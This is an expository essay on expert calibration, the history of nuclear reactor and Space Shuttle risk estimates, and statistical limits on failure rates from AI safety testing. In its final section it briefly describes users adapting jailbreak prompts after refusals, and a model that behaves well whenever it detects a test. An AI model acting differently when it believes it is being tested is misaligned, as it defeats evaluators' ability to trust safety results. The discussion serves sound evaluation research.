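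Finally, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the end points of their intervals is simpler but can mislead badly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give the example of one expert whose 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another whose interval is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think very unlikely. The average of the distributions covers most of the span from 0 to 11. In 18 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke discuss, a test at the 5% significance level rejected the hypothesis that intervals made by averaging end points were well calibrated.

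### What past panels show

Cooke and colleagues compiled the results of 49 panels that used the classical model between 2006 and 2019, on subjects from volcanoes and air traffic control to antibiotic resistance. Only 133 of the 516 experts, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05. If all of them had been calibrated, about 490 would have scored above that threshold. Most panels had one or two experts who did, and the best score in a panel was usually at least 10,000 times the worst. The database has since grown to 107 panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 seed questions, according to *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025).

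A panel can be well calibrated even when most of its members are not. If the experts give narrow intervals in different places, the equally weighted average of their distributions is wide, as in the example with 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, and this makes up for their overprecision. Averaging doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, as the embankment experts may have done.

Cooke argues that analysts can do better with performance weighting, using the weights from the classical model. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels on the seed questions that produced the weights. This is weak evidence, because the analyst chose the weights to suit those questions. A fair test requires questions that weren't used to set the weights. The questions of interest can rarely be used for this, because their answers seldom become known.

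Researchers therefore set aside some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and test the weighted panel on the questions they set aside. Robert Clemen first tried this by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage in 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the test to 40.

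Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. If an expert does badly on question 7, leaving it out raises her calibration score and so her weight, and the analyst then uses that higher weight to predict question 7. Colson and Cooke set aside 20% of the questions instead. In a panel with ten seed questions, they use eight to set the weights and two for testing, and average the results over all 45 ways of making that split. They also report that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those Cooke and Goossens published in 2008.

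Using this method, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting had the better combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more would be about 1 in 5 million. The advantage was large when the panel's best expert was well calibrated and small when no expert was.

However, performance weighting's advantage came from its information score. On the questions set aside, its average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. The combined score treats a given percentage gain in information as worth the same percentage loss in calibration. That may suit a planner but not someone setting a safety limit, for whom a miss may do far more harm than a wide interval. These results slightly favour equal weighting on whether intervals contain the truth as often as claimed.

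Performance weighting also produced more accurate best guesses. The simple average of the experts' medians was typically about 1.6 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.3 times as far as the median of the equally weighted distribution. More than half of the improvement therefore came from averaging the experts' distributions instead of their medians, which an analyst can do without seed questions.

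Cooke and colleagues then tested whether some experts are consistently better than others. For each question, they randomly reassigned a panel's answers among its members, then scored the resulting imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times per panel. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. If differences between experts were only luck, this would be expected in two or three panels.

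This is strong evidence that the differences are real. An analyst can accept that experts differ and still weight them equally, if they doubt that ten questions are enough to tell which experts are better. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that rejecting the luck hypothesis means rejecting equal weighting. The weights can also be unstable, as in their own example of a panel on melting ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The researchers calculated the weights from 13 questions at a time, which allowed 560 possible selections. Eight experts received some weight in at least one selection, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

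Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both studies that defend it, and this account of the earlier dispute also comes from his side. The best-supported findings are that most experts are overprecise and that some are consistently better than others. It is less certain how much a given panel gains from performance weights.

### The IDEA protocol

Changing how experts arrive at their intervals can also improve a panel's results. The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first study the question and answer it on their own. They then see each other's answers without names and discuss with a facilitator why the answers differ. Each expert then gives a second answer in private, and the analyst combines these, usually with equal weights. The protocol is a form of Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after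 seeing the group's. Some researchers have since used it for AI risk.

Each question asks the expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how likely the truth is to lie between the lowest and highest values. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) point out in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that psychological theory predicts better calibration from this format than from asking for an interval at a fixed confidence level. They draw on Juslin and colleagues' account of how people judge from a few remembered examples.

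Experts attach different confidence levels to their intervals, so the analyst has to rescale the intervals before comparing them. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 30 and is 60% sure that the true value lies between 20 and 40. Scaling in proportion to the confidence level multiplies the width by 90/60, which gives a 90% interval of 15 to 45. If the expert's beliefs follow a normal curve, the right factor is 1.95 and the interval is about 10 to 50. The analyst's choice of method can therefore determine whether the expert scores a hit or a miss.

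Hemming and colleagues applied the protocol to predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. They reported that the discussion improved the experts' answers and that the pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals. Some individuals remained far from calibrated. Dharmarathne and colleagues examined four of the reef experts, who had answered most of the questions at a single confidence level. Three gave 80% intervals, which contained the truth 69%, 75% and 77% of the time. The fourth gave 90% intervals, and only 5 of 13 contained the truth. These results show that the protocol does not guarantee calibration, though four people picked for convenience are not enough to estimate how well it works on average.

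Discussion may also do harm if the experts talk each other into the same mistake. Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels of at least ten experts each, though not specifically IDEA panels, and found that the experts' average calibration scores were lower where their medians tended to fall on the same side of the truth. Agreement after a discussion is therefore not by itself a reason to trust the panel's interval.

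### How little a short test can tell

Most panels answer 10 to 20 seed questions. The usual way to test a claim of 90% coverage is to reject it if a calibrated expert would do so badly less than 5% of the time. With 10 questions, this means rejecting the claim at six or fewer hits, with 20 questions at 15 or fewer, and with 70 questions at 58 or fewer. The chance of catching an overprecise expert is then:

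| Expert's true coverage | 10 questions | 20 questions | 70 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 37% | 77% |
| 70% | 35% | 76% | 99% |
| 60% | 62% | 95% | over 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 99% | over 99% |

An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time misses twice as often as claimed, yet passes a test of 20 questions nearly two times in three. Twenty questions are enough to catch most people who do as badly as those in the study by McKenzie and colleagues, whose 90% intervals contained the truth about 40% of the time. But many of the 133 experts who passed in Cooke's database may still have given intervals that were too narrow. A short test also makes the best expert in a panel look better than they are, because the top score is usually due partly to luck.

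Passing such a test shows only that there was not enough evidence to call the expert miscalibrated. Dharmarathne and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, in which the analyst assumes that the expert is not calibrated and gives up this assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. The analyst must first decide how far an expert's true coverage may be from the stated level. Dharmarathne and colleagues allow five percentage points, so an expert who gives 90% intervals counts as calibrated if their true coverage is between 85% and 95%. They limit the chance of wrongly passing an expert outside this range to 5%.

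A common way to test experts' calibration is to check whether their hit rate equals the stated level. This is a bad test because a perfectly calibrated expert becomes less likely to match that level exactly as the number of questions grows. If passing requires exactly 90% hits, such an expert passes 39% of the time with 10 questions but only 13% of the time with 100.

The equivalence test improves slowly as questions are added. It identifies calibrated experts more often than the exact match does only when there are at least about 80 questions. With 250 questions, an expert needs 223 to 231 hits to pass outright, and a perfectly calibrated expert scores in that range only about 63% of the time. Dharmarathne and colleagues consider even 50 seed questions an incredible burden on experts and conclude that formal tests of calibration may be prohibitively expensive.

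The test was also tried on a panel of 21 experts who had advised on where to bury radioactive waste in Japan. The two experts with the most hits had 90% intervals that contained the true value on 14 and 12 of 16 questions, and the test certified neither as calibrated. But an ordinary 5% test would not reject the claim of 90% coverage for either of them, since a calibrated expert gets 12 or fewer hits out of 16 about 7% of the time. Sixteen questions are therefore too few to tell whether the second expert is calibrated.

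The number of questions needed depends on what the analyst wants to know. Certifying that coverage is within five points of 90% takes hundreds of questions, while finding out that an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth half the time takes about 20. Analysts can also pool answers across experts to learn about the group. In the space-debris study that Clemen and Lichtendahl used, seven experts answered the same 26 questions. From their answers, the model estimated a 94% chance that a new expert from the same field, with no track record, would set the upper ends of intervals too low. It widened such an expert's 90% interval from 400 to 500 to 38 to 1,202.

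### From seed questions to the questions of interest

Testing experts on seed questions is useful only if those who do well on them also do well on the questions of interest. Clemen and Lichtendahl state this assumption more precisely: the analyst must regard the seed questions and the new question as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the answers, the analyst has no reason to expect the expert's errors to differ from one question to another. This is plausible in their example, since the 26 seed questions were about the number of tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years, and the new question was about the following year.

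It is less plausible that performance on seed questions carries over to questions of a different kind. The tests on questions that researchers set aside show only that performance carries over from some seed questions to others in the same set, because the questions set aside are seed questions too.

The surveys of finance executives give some evidence that interval width is a persistent habit. Executives who gave narrower intervals than their peers in one survey tended to do so again a year or more later, with a correlation of 0.53. Those who were more overprecise about the stock market also gave narrower ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Questions on a related subject may therefore reveal something about how a person sets intervals. The Canadian intelligence analysts improved on intervals after training, but their gains did not carry over to two-choice questions,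 so a change in the form of the question may matter more than a change of subject.

Coverage also depends on the conditions. Between June 2003 and November 2006, when the stock market was calm, the executives' 80% intervals contained the outcome 59% of the time. In quarters when option prices implied more volatility than usual, they contained it only 23% of the time. The executives lowered the bottom ends of their intervals in turbulent times, but not nearly enough. An analyst who had tested them in the calm years would have had far too much confidence in them during the crash of 2008, even though the people and the question were much the same. Estimates of AI catastrophe face a further problem, because calibration on short-run forecasts may not carry over to long-run ones.

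Choosing good seed questions therefore takes much of the effort. Cooke and colleagues recommend imagining the experiment that would settle the question of interest, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. On the ice-sheet panel, the team spent more time agreeing on the best set of seed questions than writing them.

An analyst running an AI risk panel could ask the experts how many ransomware attacks a government agency recorded last quarter, or how much money those attacks cost. These would be reasonable seed questions for a forecast of next year's ransomware losses. They would be a much weaker test of an expert's range for the damage from a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out, because the analyst would have good reason to expect larger errors there. If the panel also had to estimate the yearly chance of such an attack, the analyst could not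 write a seed question of the same form, because no record shows what last year's chance was.

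## Accident probabilities for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

In the 1950s and 1960s, nuclear engineers wanted to know how often a power reactor's core would overheat and melt, but no large American reactor of the usual type had had such an accident. Their estimates varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 poll in which experts put the chance of a major accident at about 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). In 1965, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission could say only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years, and another estimate from that period was between 10^-8 and 10^-16. The Commission's staff considered both useless.

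In 1972 the Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate a better figure. The Commission's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published his team's final report in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400.

### How the study arrived at its range

Rasmussen's team began with event trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a large pipe breaking, and branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether the system works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, this sequence melts the core once in a million reactor-years. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that melt the core gives the total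 frequency of core melts.

The team often had no records of a whole system failing, so it estimated the system's failure probability with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In the study's example, the safety equipment loses power if either the alternating current or the direct current fails. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the analyst adds the two to get a chance of about 0.002 that at least one fails. The alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. The analyst continues down the tree until reaching parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves. The team also included mistakes by operators and maintenance workers.

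They applied this method to one pressurized water reactor and one boiling water reactor, the two types in general use in the United States. They estimated 6 × 10^-5 core melts per reactor-year for the first and 3 × 10^-5 for the second, and combined these into a single estimate of about 5 × 10^-5, or 1 in 20,000. Small leaks and unplanned shutdowns contributed far more to this estimate than large pipe breaks did.

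The failure rates of the parts were uncertain, so the team gave them ranges, and a computer program used these and the fault trees to calculate a range for each system's probability of failure. For core melt, the study gave an upper bound of 3 × 10^-4, or about 1 in 3,300, and said that the true value would "almost certainly not exceed" it. The top of this probability interval is only six times the central estimate.

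### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

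Lewis and colleagues blamed a lack of data, poor statistics and the study's treatment of failures with a common cause. Other flaws made the estimate too high. The study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, and it often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. They had no way to weigh these errors against each other. One can be sure that a range is too narrow without knowing whether its middle should be higher or lower. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought that Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

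The NRC accepted the findings. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It also withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which had compared reactor accidents with better-understood risks such as air crashes. However, it supported wider use of the method and told its staff they could use it to compare accident sequences where the data were good enough.

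Not everyone thought the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It agreed that the study's 5%-to-95% error bars were too small, and put the factor at 13, but concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, and at most 4 times too low. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, leaned the other way, doubting that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

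### What the reactor record can show

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study's event trees allowed only for a complete core melt or none, and doubtful cases were treated as complete melts, so it is fair to count this accident as a core melt.

The simplest comparison uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of accidents when they happen independently at a constant average rate. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors by 1978. The study's central estimate of 5 × 10^-5 accidents per reactor-year gives an expected 300 × 5 × 10^-5 = 0.015 accidents in that time. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − e^-0.015, or about 1.5%. At the study's upper bound, the chance is about 9%.

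The result depends heavily on which reactors one counts. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and all the world's power reactors for about 20,000, of which about 16,000 come from pressurized and boiling water reactors. An error of 10% in these totals would not change the conclusions. The table also includes the 1986 accident at Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima, where three cores melted.

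| Reactors counted | Reactor-years | Accidents | Expected at central estimate | Expected at upper bound | Chance of this many or more, central estimate | Chance of this many or more, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US reactors to 1979 | 300 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.09 | 1.5% | 9% |
| US reactors to date | 5,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 22% | 78% |
| Pressurized and boiling water reactors worldwide | 16,000 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19% | 95% |
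| All reactors, Fukushima counted once | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8% | 94% |
| All reactors, each Fukushima core counted | 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.4% | 71% |

The study covered large American water reactors, and its team thought it fairly reasonable to extend the results to the first 100. Chernobyl does not belong in the comparison, because it was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Fukushima is a harder case because its boiling water reactors were of a type the study covered, but the study had dismissed floods and tidal waves as a significant risk on the basis of American design requirements, which did not apply in Japan. If Fukushima is included, it should count as one accident, since a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns and the Poisson calculation assumes independent accidents.

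That leaves the American record, which looked bad for the study in 1979 but looks unremarkable today, because American reactors have had no other core melt in the 47 years since Three Mile Island. This may be luck, or the reactors may have become safer after the accident. If they did, the later years are weak evidence about the reactors of 1975, which the study described.

Even if the accident rate never changed, one accident in 5,000 reactor-years gives an exact 90% confidence interval from about 1 in 97,000 to 1 in 1,050 per reactor-year, a factor of more than 90. The study's central estimate and upper bound both fall inside this interval, but the central estimate and upper bound of a much wider range would too. We therefore can't tell from the record whether Lewis and colleagues were right about the error bounds. The record is some evidence against the idea that the estimate was 12 times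 too high, because a rate one-twelfth of the central estimate would have given only a 2% chance of even one American accident.

### The Space Shuttle

Estimates for the Space Shuttle are easier to compare with outcomes, because it flew 135 times and was much more dangerous per flight than a reactor is per year. NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one.

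In 1995, a contractor did a fuller analysis for NASA, using event trees and fault trees as Rasmussen's team had. Its central estimate was 1 in 145, with a range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. The table shows how well each figure fits the full record.

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.001 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
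| 1 in 230 (low end, 1995) | 0.6 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 76 (high end, 1995) | 1.8 | 53% |

Two losses in 135 flights give an exact 90% confidence interval from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22. Management's figure is more than 250 times lower than the bottom of this interval, so the record rules it out. The engineers' figure and the entire 1995 range fall inside the interval.

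The Shuttle's record supports the 1995 range less than it seems to, because the analysts already knew about *Challenger*. Only the 68 or so flights after the forecast can test it, and one of them ended in a loss. The chance of at least one loss in that many flights is 26% at the low end of the range and 59% at the high end, so the outcome was unsurprising at either end. A range from 1 in 60 to 1 in 30 would have passed the same test. NASA also redesigned the booster rockets after *Challenger*, so the 135 flights did not all carry the same risk.

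### Why the ranges come out too narrow

The ranges in these studies mainly describe uncertainty about the inputs, such as how often a pump fails. Like statistical confidence intervals, they leave out the chance that the model's assumptions are wrong. A common error is to treat failures as independent when they share a cause.

Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, either of which can keep it safe, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. An analyst who is unsure of each generator's failure rate by a factor of two either way gets a range from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 2,500 for losing both. Now suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from causes that disable both, such as contaminated fuel. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in 930, well outside the range. Better data on single generators would narrow the range without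 making it more accurate.

Reactor makers had made this kind of mistake before the study. Wellock describes a dispute over the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric put it below 1 in 400 trillion, which is about as small as the chance of five independent failures that each have a chance of 1 in 1,000. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. One of them, E. P. Epler, allowed for the possibility that a single cause, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, could make several parts fail together. A defect had disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

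Rasmussen's team knew about shared causes of failure and searched hard for them, but Lewis and colleagues still thought the team had not handled them adequately. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off power from the outside grid and the tsunami flooded the backup generators, two failures that had to occur together in the study's example fault tree. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes that the earthquake was larger than people had thought possible on that fault.

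A study may also omit a scenario. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it very unlikely that they had missed anything that would change the result much. Seven months before the final report came out, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to foam rubber in the room where the control cables ran. According to Astral Codex Ten, the fire disrupted the controls for emergency cooling, and metal plates blocked access to the fire-suppression triggers. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. But they also said the study gave too little credit to improvisation like that at Browns Ferry.

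Later analysts found more omissions of both kinds. By the time of NUREG-1150, a second major risk study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they had discovered that failing seals on the coolant pumps could lead to core damage, and that systems depended on each other in ways the first study had largely missed. They had also found new ways for operators to recover from an accident. The NRC warned readers to treat core-damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution.

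Some errors lie in assumptions that apply to the whole model. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, objects that risk studies assume plants always follow safety rules and have no design faults, despite more than a thousand reported violations a year and hundreds of reported design faults. WASH-1400 did usually assume that equipment was properly designed, although the team checked a sample. The trees also simplify how things fail. Lewis and colleagues point out that a real valve may leak instead of being fully open or closed, and that fires vary in size.

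Analysts can allow for such errors explicitly, but the allowance tends to dominate the result. If a model's estimate is 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and the analysts see a 10% chance that an omission makes the true rate 1 in 1,000, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000145. This is almost three times the model's figure, and the 95% point of the range rises to 1 in 1,000. Most of the expected risk now comes from the 10% chance, which is the analysts' guess about their own work and cannot be calculated from a fault tree.

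### Are such estimates worth making?

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews research on whether expert judgements of the risk of major accidents are valid. It considers whether private information, an understanding of causes, or general forecasting skill could make experts better than other people at such forecasts.

Private information helps little because there are few past accidents to know about, and experts on such accidents lack the regular feedback that weather forecasters get. Rae and Alexander cite a study in which insurance underwriters judged death rates, a subject close to their daily work, and did only slightly better than lay people. They report that experts lose even this small advantage when the answer becomes known only after the forecast, but still give narrower ranges than lay people. Tournaments on world events suggest that general forecasting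 skill exists, but people can recognize it only from past results, and there are too few of these for rare accidents.

An understanding of causes is more promising. Rae and Alexander think it plausible that experts deserve special weight on well-understood, local mechanisms, such as how a structure behaves under load. By that standard, an engineer's judgement of how a valve fails is worth more than their judgement that a fault tree is complete, and the overall accident rate depends on both. Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether breaking a problem into parts improves forecasts. Averaging several experts' estimates usually helps, but they found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining estimates do better. One review they cite identified more than 30 papers that used Bayesian belief networks to estimate the risk of accidents at sea, and none showed that the method made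 estimates more accurate.

They conclude that expert estimates are not fit to measure risk, and that analysts should put more effort into describing dangers and less into quantifying them. They quote Feynman's complaint that "engineering judgement" at NASA meant that people were "going to make up numbers".

The Shuttle record suggests this conclusion is too sweeping. The engineers' 1 in 100 was also a judgement, and it was about right, while management's figure was wrong by a factor of hundreds. Listening to the engineers would have left a decision maker much better informed. But this is a single case, and it shows only that some people could get within a factor of a few of the truth, not that anyone could give a calibrated 90% interval. Rae and Alexander's doubts are much more convincing for claims that precise, and for events too rare to check.

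Wellock, the NRC's historian, argues that WASH-1400 was valuable despite its flawed calculations. The Atomic Energy Commission had expected it to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but the 1974 draft put the chance at 1 in 17,000. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study drew attention to small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause. The Three Mile Island accident began with a minor fault, a valve that stuck open, and bad decisions by operators. An analyst can often rank dangers correctly even when all the absolute figures are off by the same factor, although a scenario missing from the model will also be missing from the ranking.

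A good ranking of risks is useful only if people act on it. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect what the study had found about small leaks and human error, and according to Wellock the study's insights entered the regulations only after Three Mile Island. The industry acted quickly on another finding, that a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core melts in pressurized water reactors. The affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. People now often cite such successes to argue for building numerical risk models of AI.

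## Failure-rate limits from tests in which nothing failed

The reactor and Shuttle records contained accidents, but developers who test an AI system before release often see no failures. Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every one. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, and the testers can calculate an upper limit for it.

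### The upper limit

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen tests, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

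A thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. A system with that failure rate would fail about 30,000 times in ten million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a limit of 0.57%, or one failure in 174, for a model that passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public test set. With very few tests, the limit is high even if nothing fails. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate after 20 trials with no false alarms.

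The range from zero to the limit is a 95% interval, and no track record is needed to justify that level. The interval misses the true failure rate only if the rate is above the limit, and in that case the system has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Whatever the true rate, the chance of getting both a clean run and a limit that is too low is therefore at most 5%. This holds only if the tests are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

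Even then, a test with no failures may do little to separate a safe model from a less safe one. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520 in AdvBench. One that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model. The same test is much more useful when failures are common, since a clean run is almost 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

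### How tests of AI models break the assumptions

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. If 1,000 prompts consist of ten versions each of 100 templates, and all versions of a template get the same response, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. Weaker correlation also reduces the effective number of tests, which statisticians approximate by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones, and the limit is about 1%. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result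 is the same.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early chatbot, on 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out the failure rate per response from these figures, although users receive responses one at a time.

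Test prompts are also rarely a random sample of what users will ask. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average text similarity of about 0.18 to each other but less than 0.06 to the real queries. The test prompts could still be harder than anything users will send, which would make the failure-rate limit cautious, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

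Users who want a harmful answer will also adapt, changing their request after each refusal. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse and share it, so a model that fails on one prompt in a million may then fail thousands of times in a day. Testers can imitate these users, but an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run only one independent trial. By the formula above, 20 such trials without a successful attack would still allow an attack success rate of up to 13.9%.

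If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, even a million tests without a failure provide no evidence of how it behaves in use when it does not detect a test. Kaur recommends first trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often the test reveals that ability. This check will overstate how well the test works if the model under examination detects tests and the comparison model does not.

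Finally, companies replace or retrain their models every few months. Three million tests without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate of the tested version only. A developer can apply that limit to the next version only by assuming that the changes did not raise the failure rate.

### Measured coverage of error bars on AI evaluations

Most evaluations include some failures, and researchers report a score with error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate them for language models. The standard 95% interval for a share s of n questions is

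s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few questions. If a model passes every test, the formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how often standard 95% intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 test sets of each size for each accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The Wilson interval, an older formula that does not shrink to zero width when every answer is right, came close to 95% even with few questions. So did a simple Bayesian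 interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all accuracies, and the shortfall is much larger when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions and is tested on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the standard interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

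Correlated questions can make intervals just as unreliable in tests of ordinary size. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this using a small mathematics model's answers to school problems written from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the 95% intervals contained the model's score on the whole pool 99% of the time. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, this hit rate fell to 51%, because the intervals were about as wide as before but the scores varied more than three times as much from one sample to the next. Qiu also used the published results of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Intervals based on 40 tasks had a hit rate of 95% when the tasks were a random sample and 83% when they all came from one project.

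Miller recommends calculating error bars that allow for groups of related questions. This works poorly when there are few groups, because it is then hard to estimate how much groups differ. In Qiu's experiment, resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with ten templates, and the equivalent method for programming tasks gave 0% with one project. Estimating the correlation within groups from other results worked better. This correlation was 0.74 on a separate set of school problems, so Qiu widened the intervals for ten problems per template by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. Widening of this kind brought coverage to between 93% and 98%, but coverage was still as low as 76% for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

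Repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look good can also make an interval unreliable. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that updates its interval after each round of questions and stops once the interval is narrow enough. On real language-model evaluations, its 95% intervals missed the true value less than 5% of the time at the stopping point.

In all these experiments, the "truth" was a known simulated value or the score on a larger pool of similar questions. The experiments therefore show only that researchers can calibrate error bars for a pool if they know how the questions are related.

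### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A test with no failures shows only that each response was acceptable, but some prompts may have come close to producing a failure. Language model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use these estimates to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

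The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under its assumptions, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^-4. The exponent has gone from -6 to -4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^-1.8, or 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

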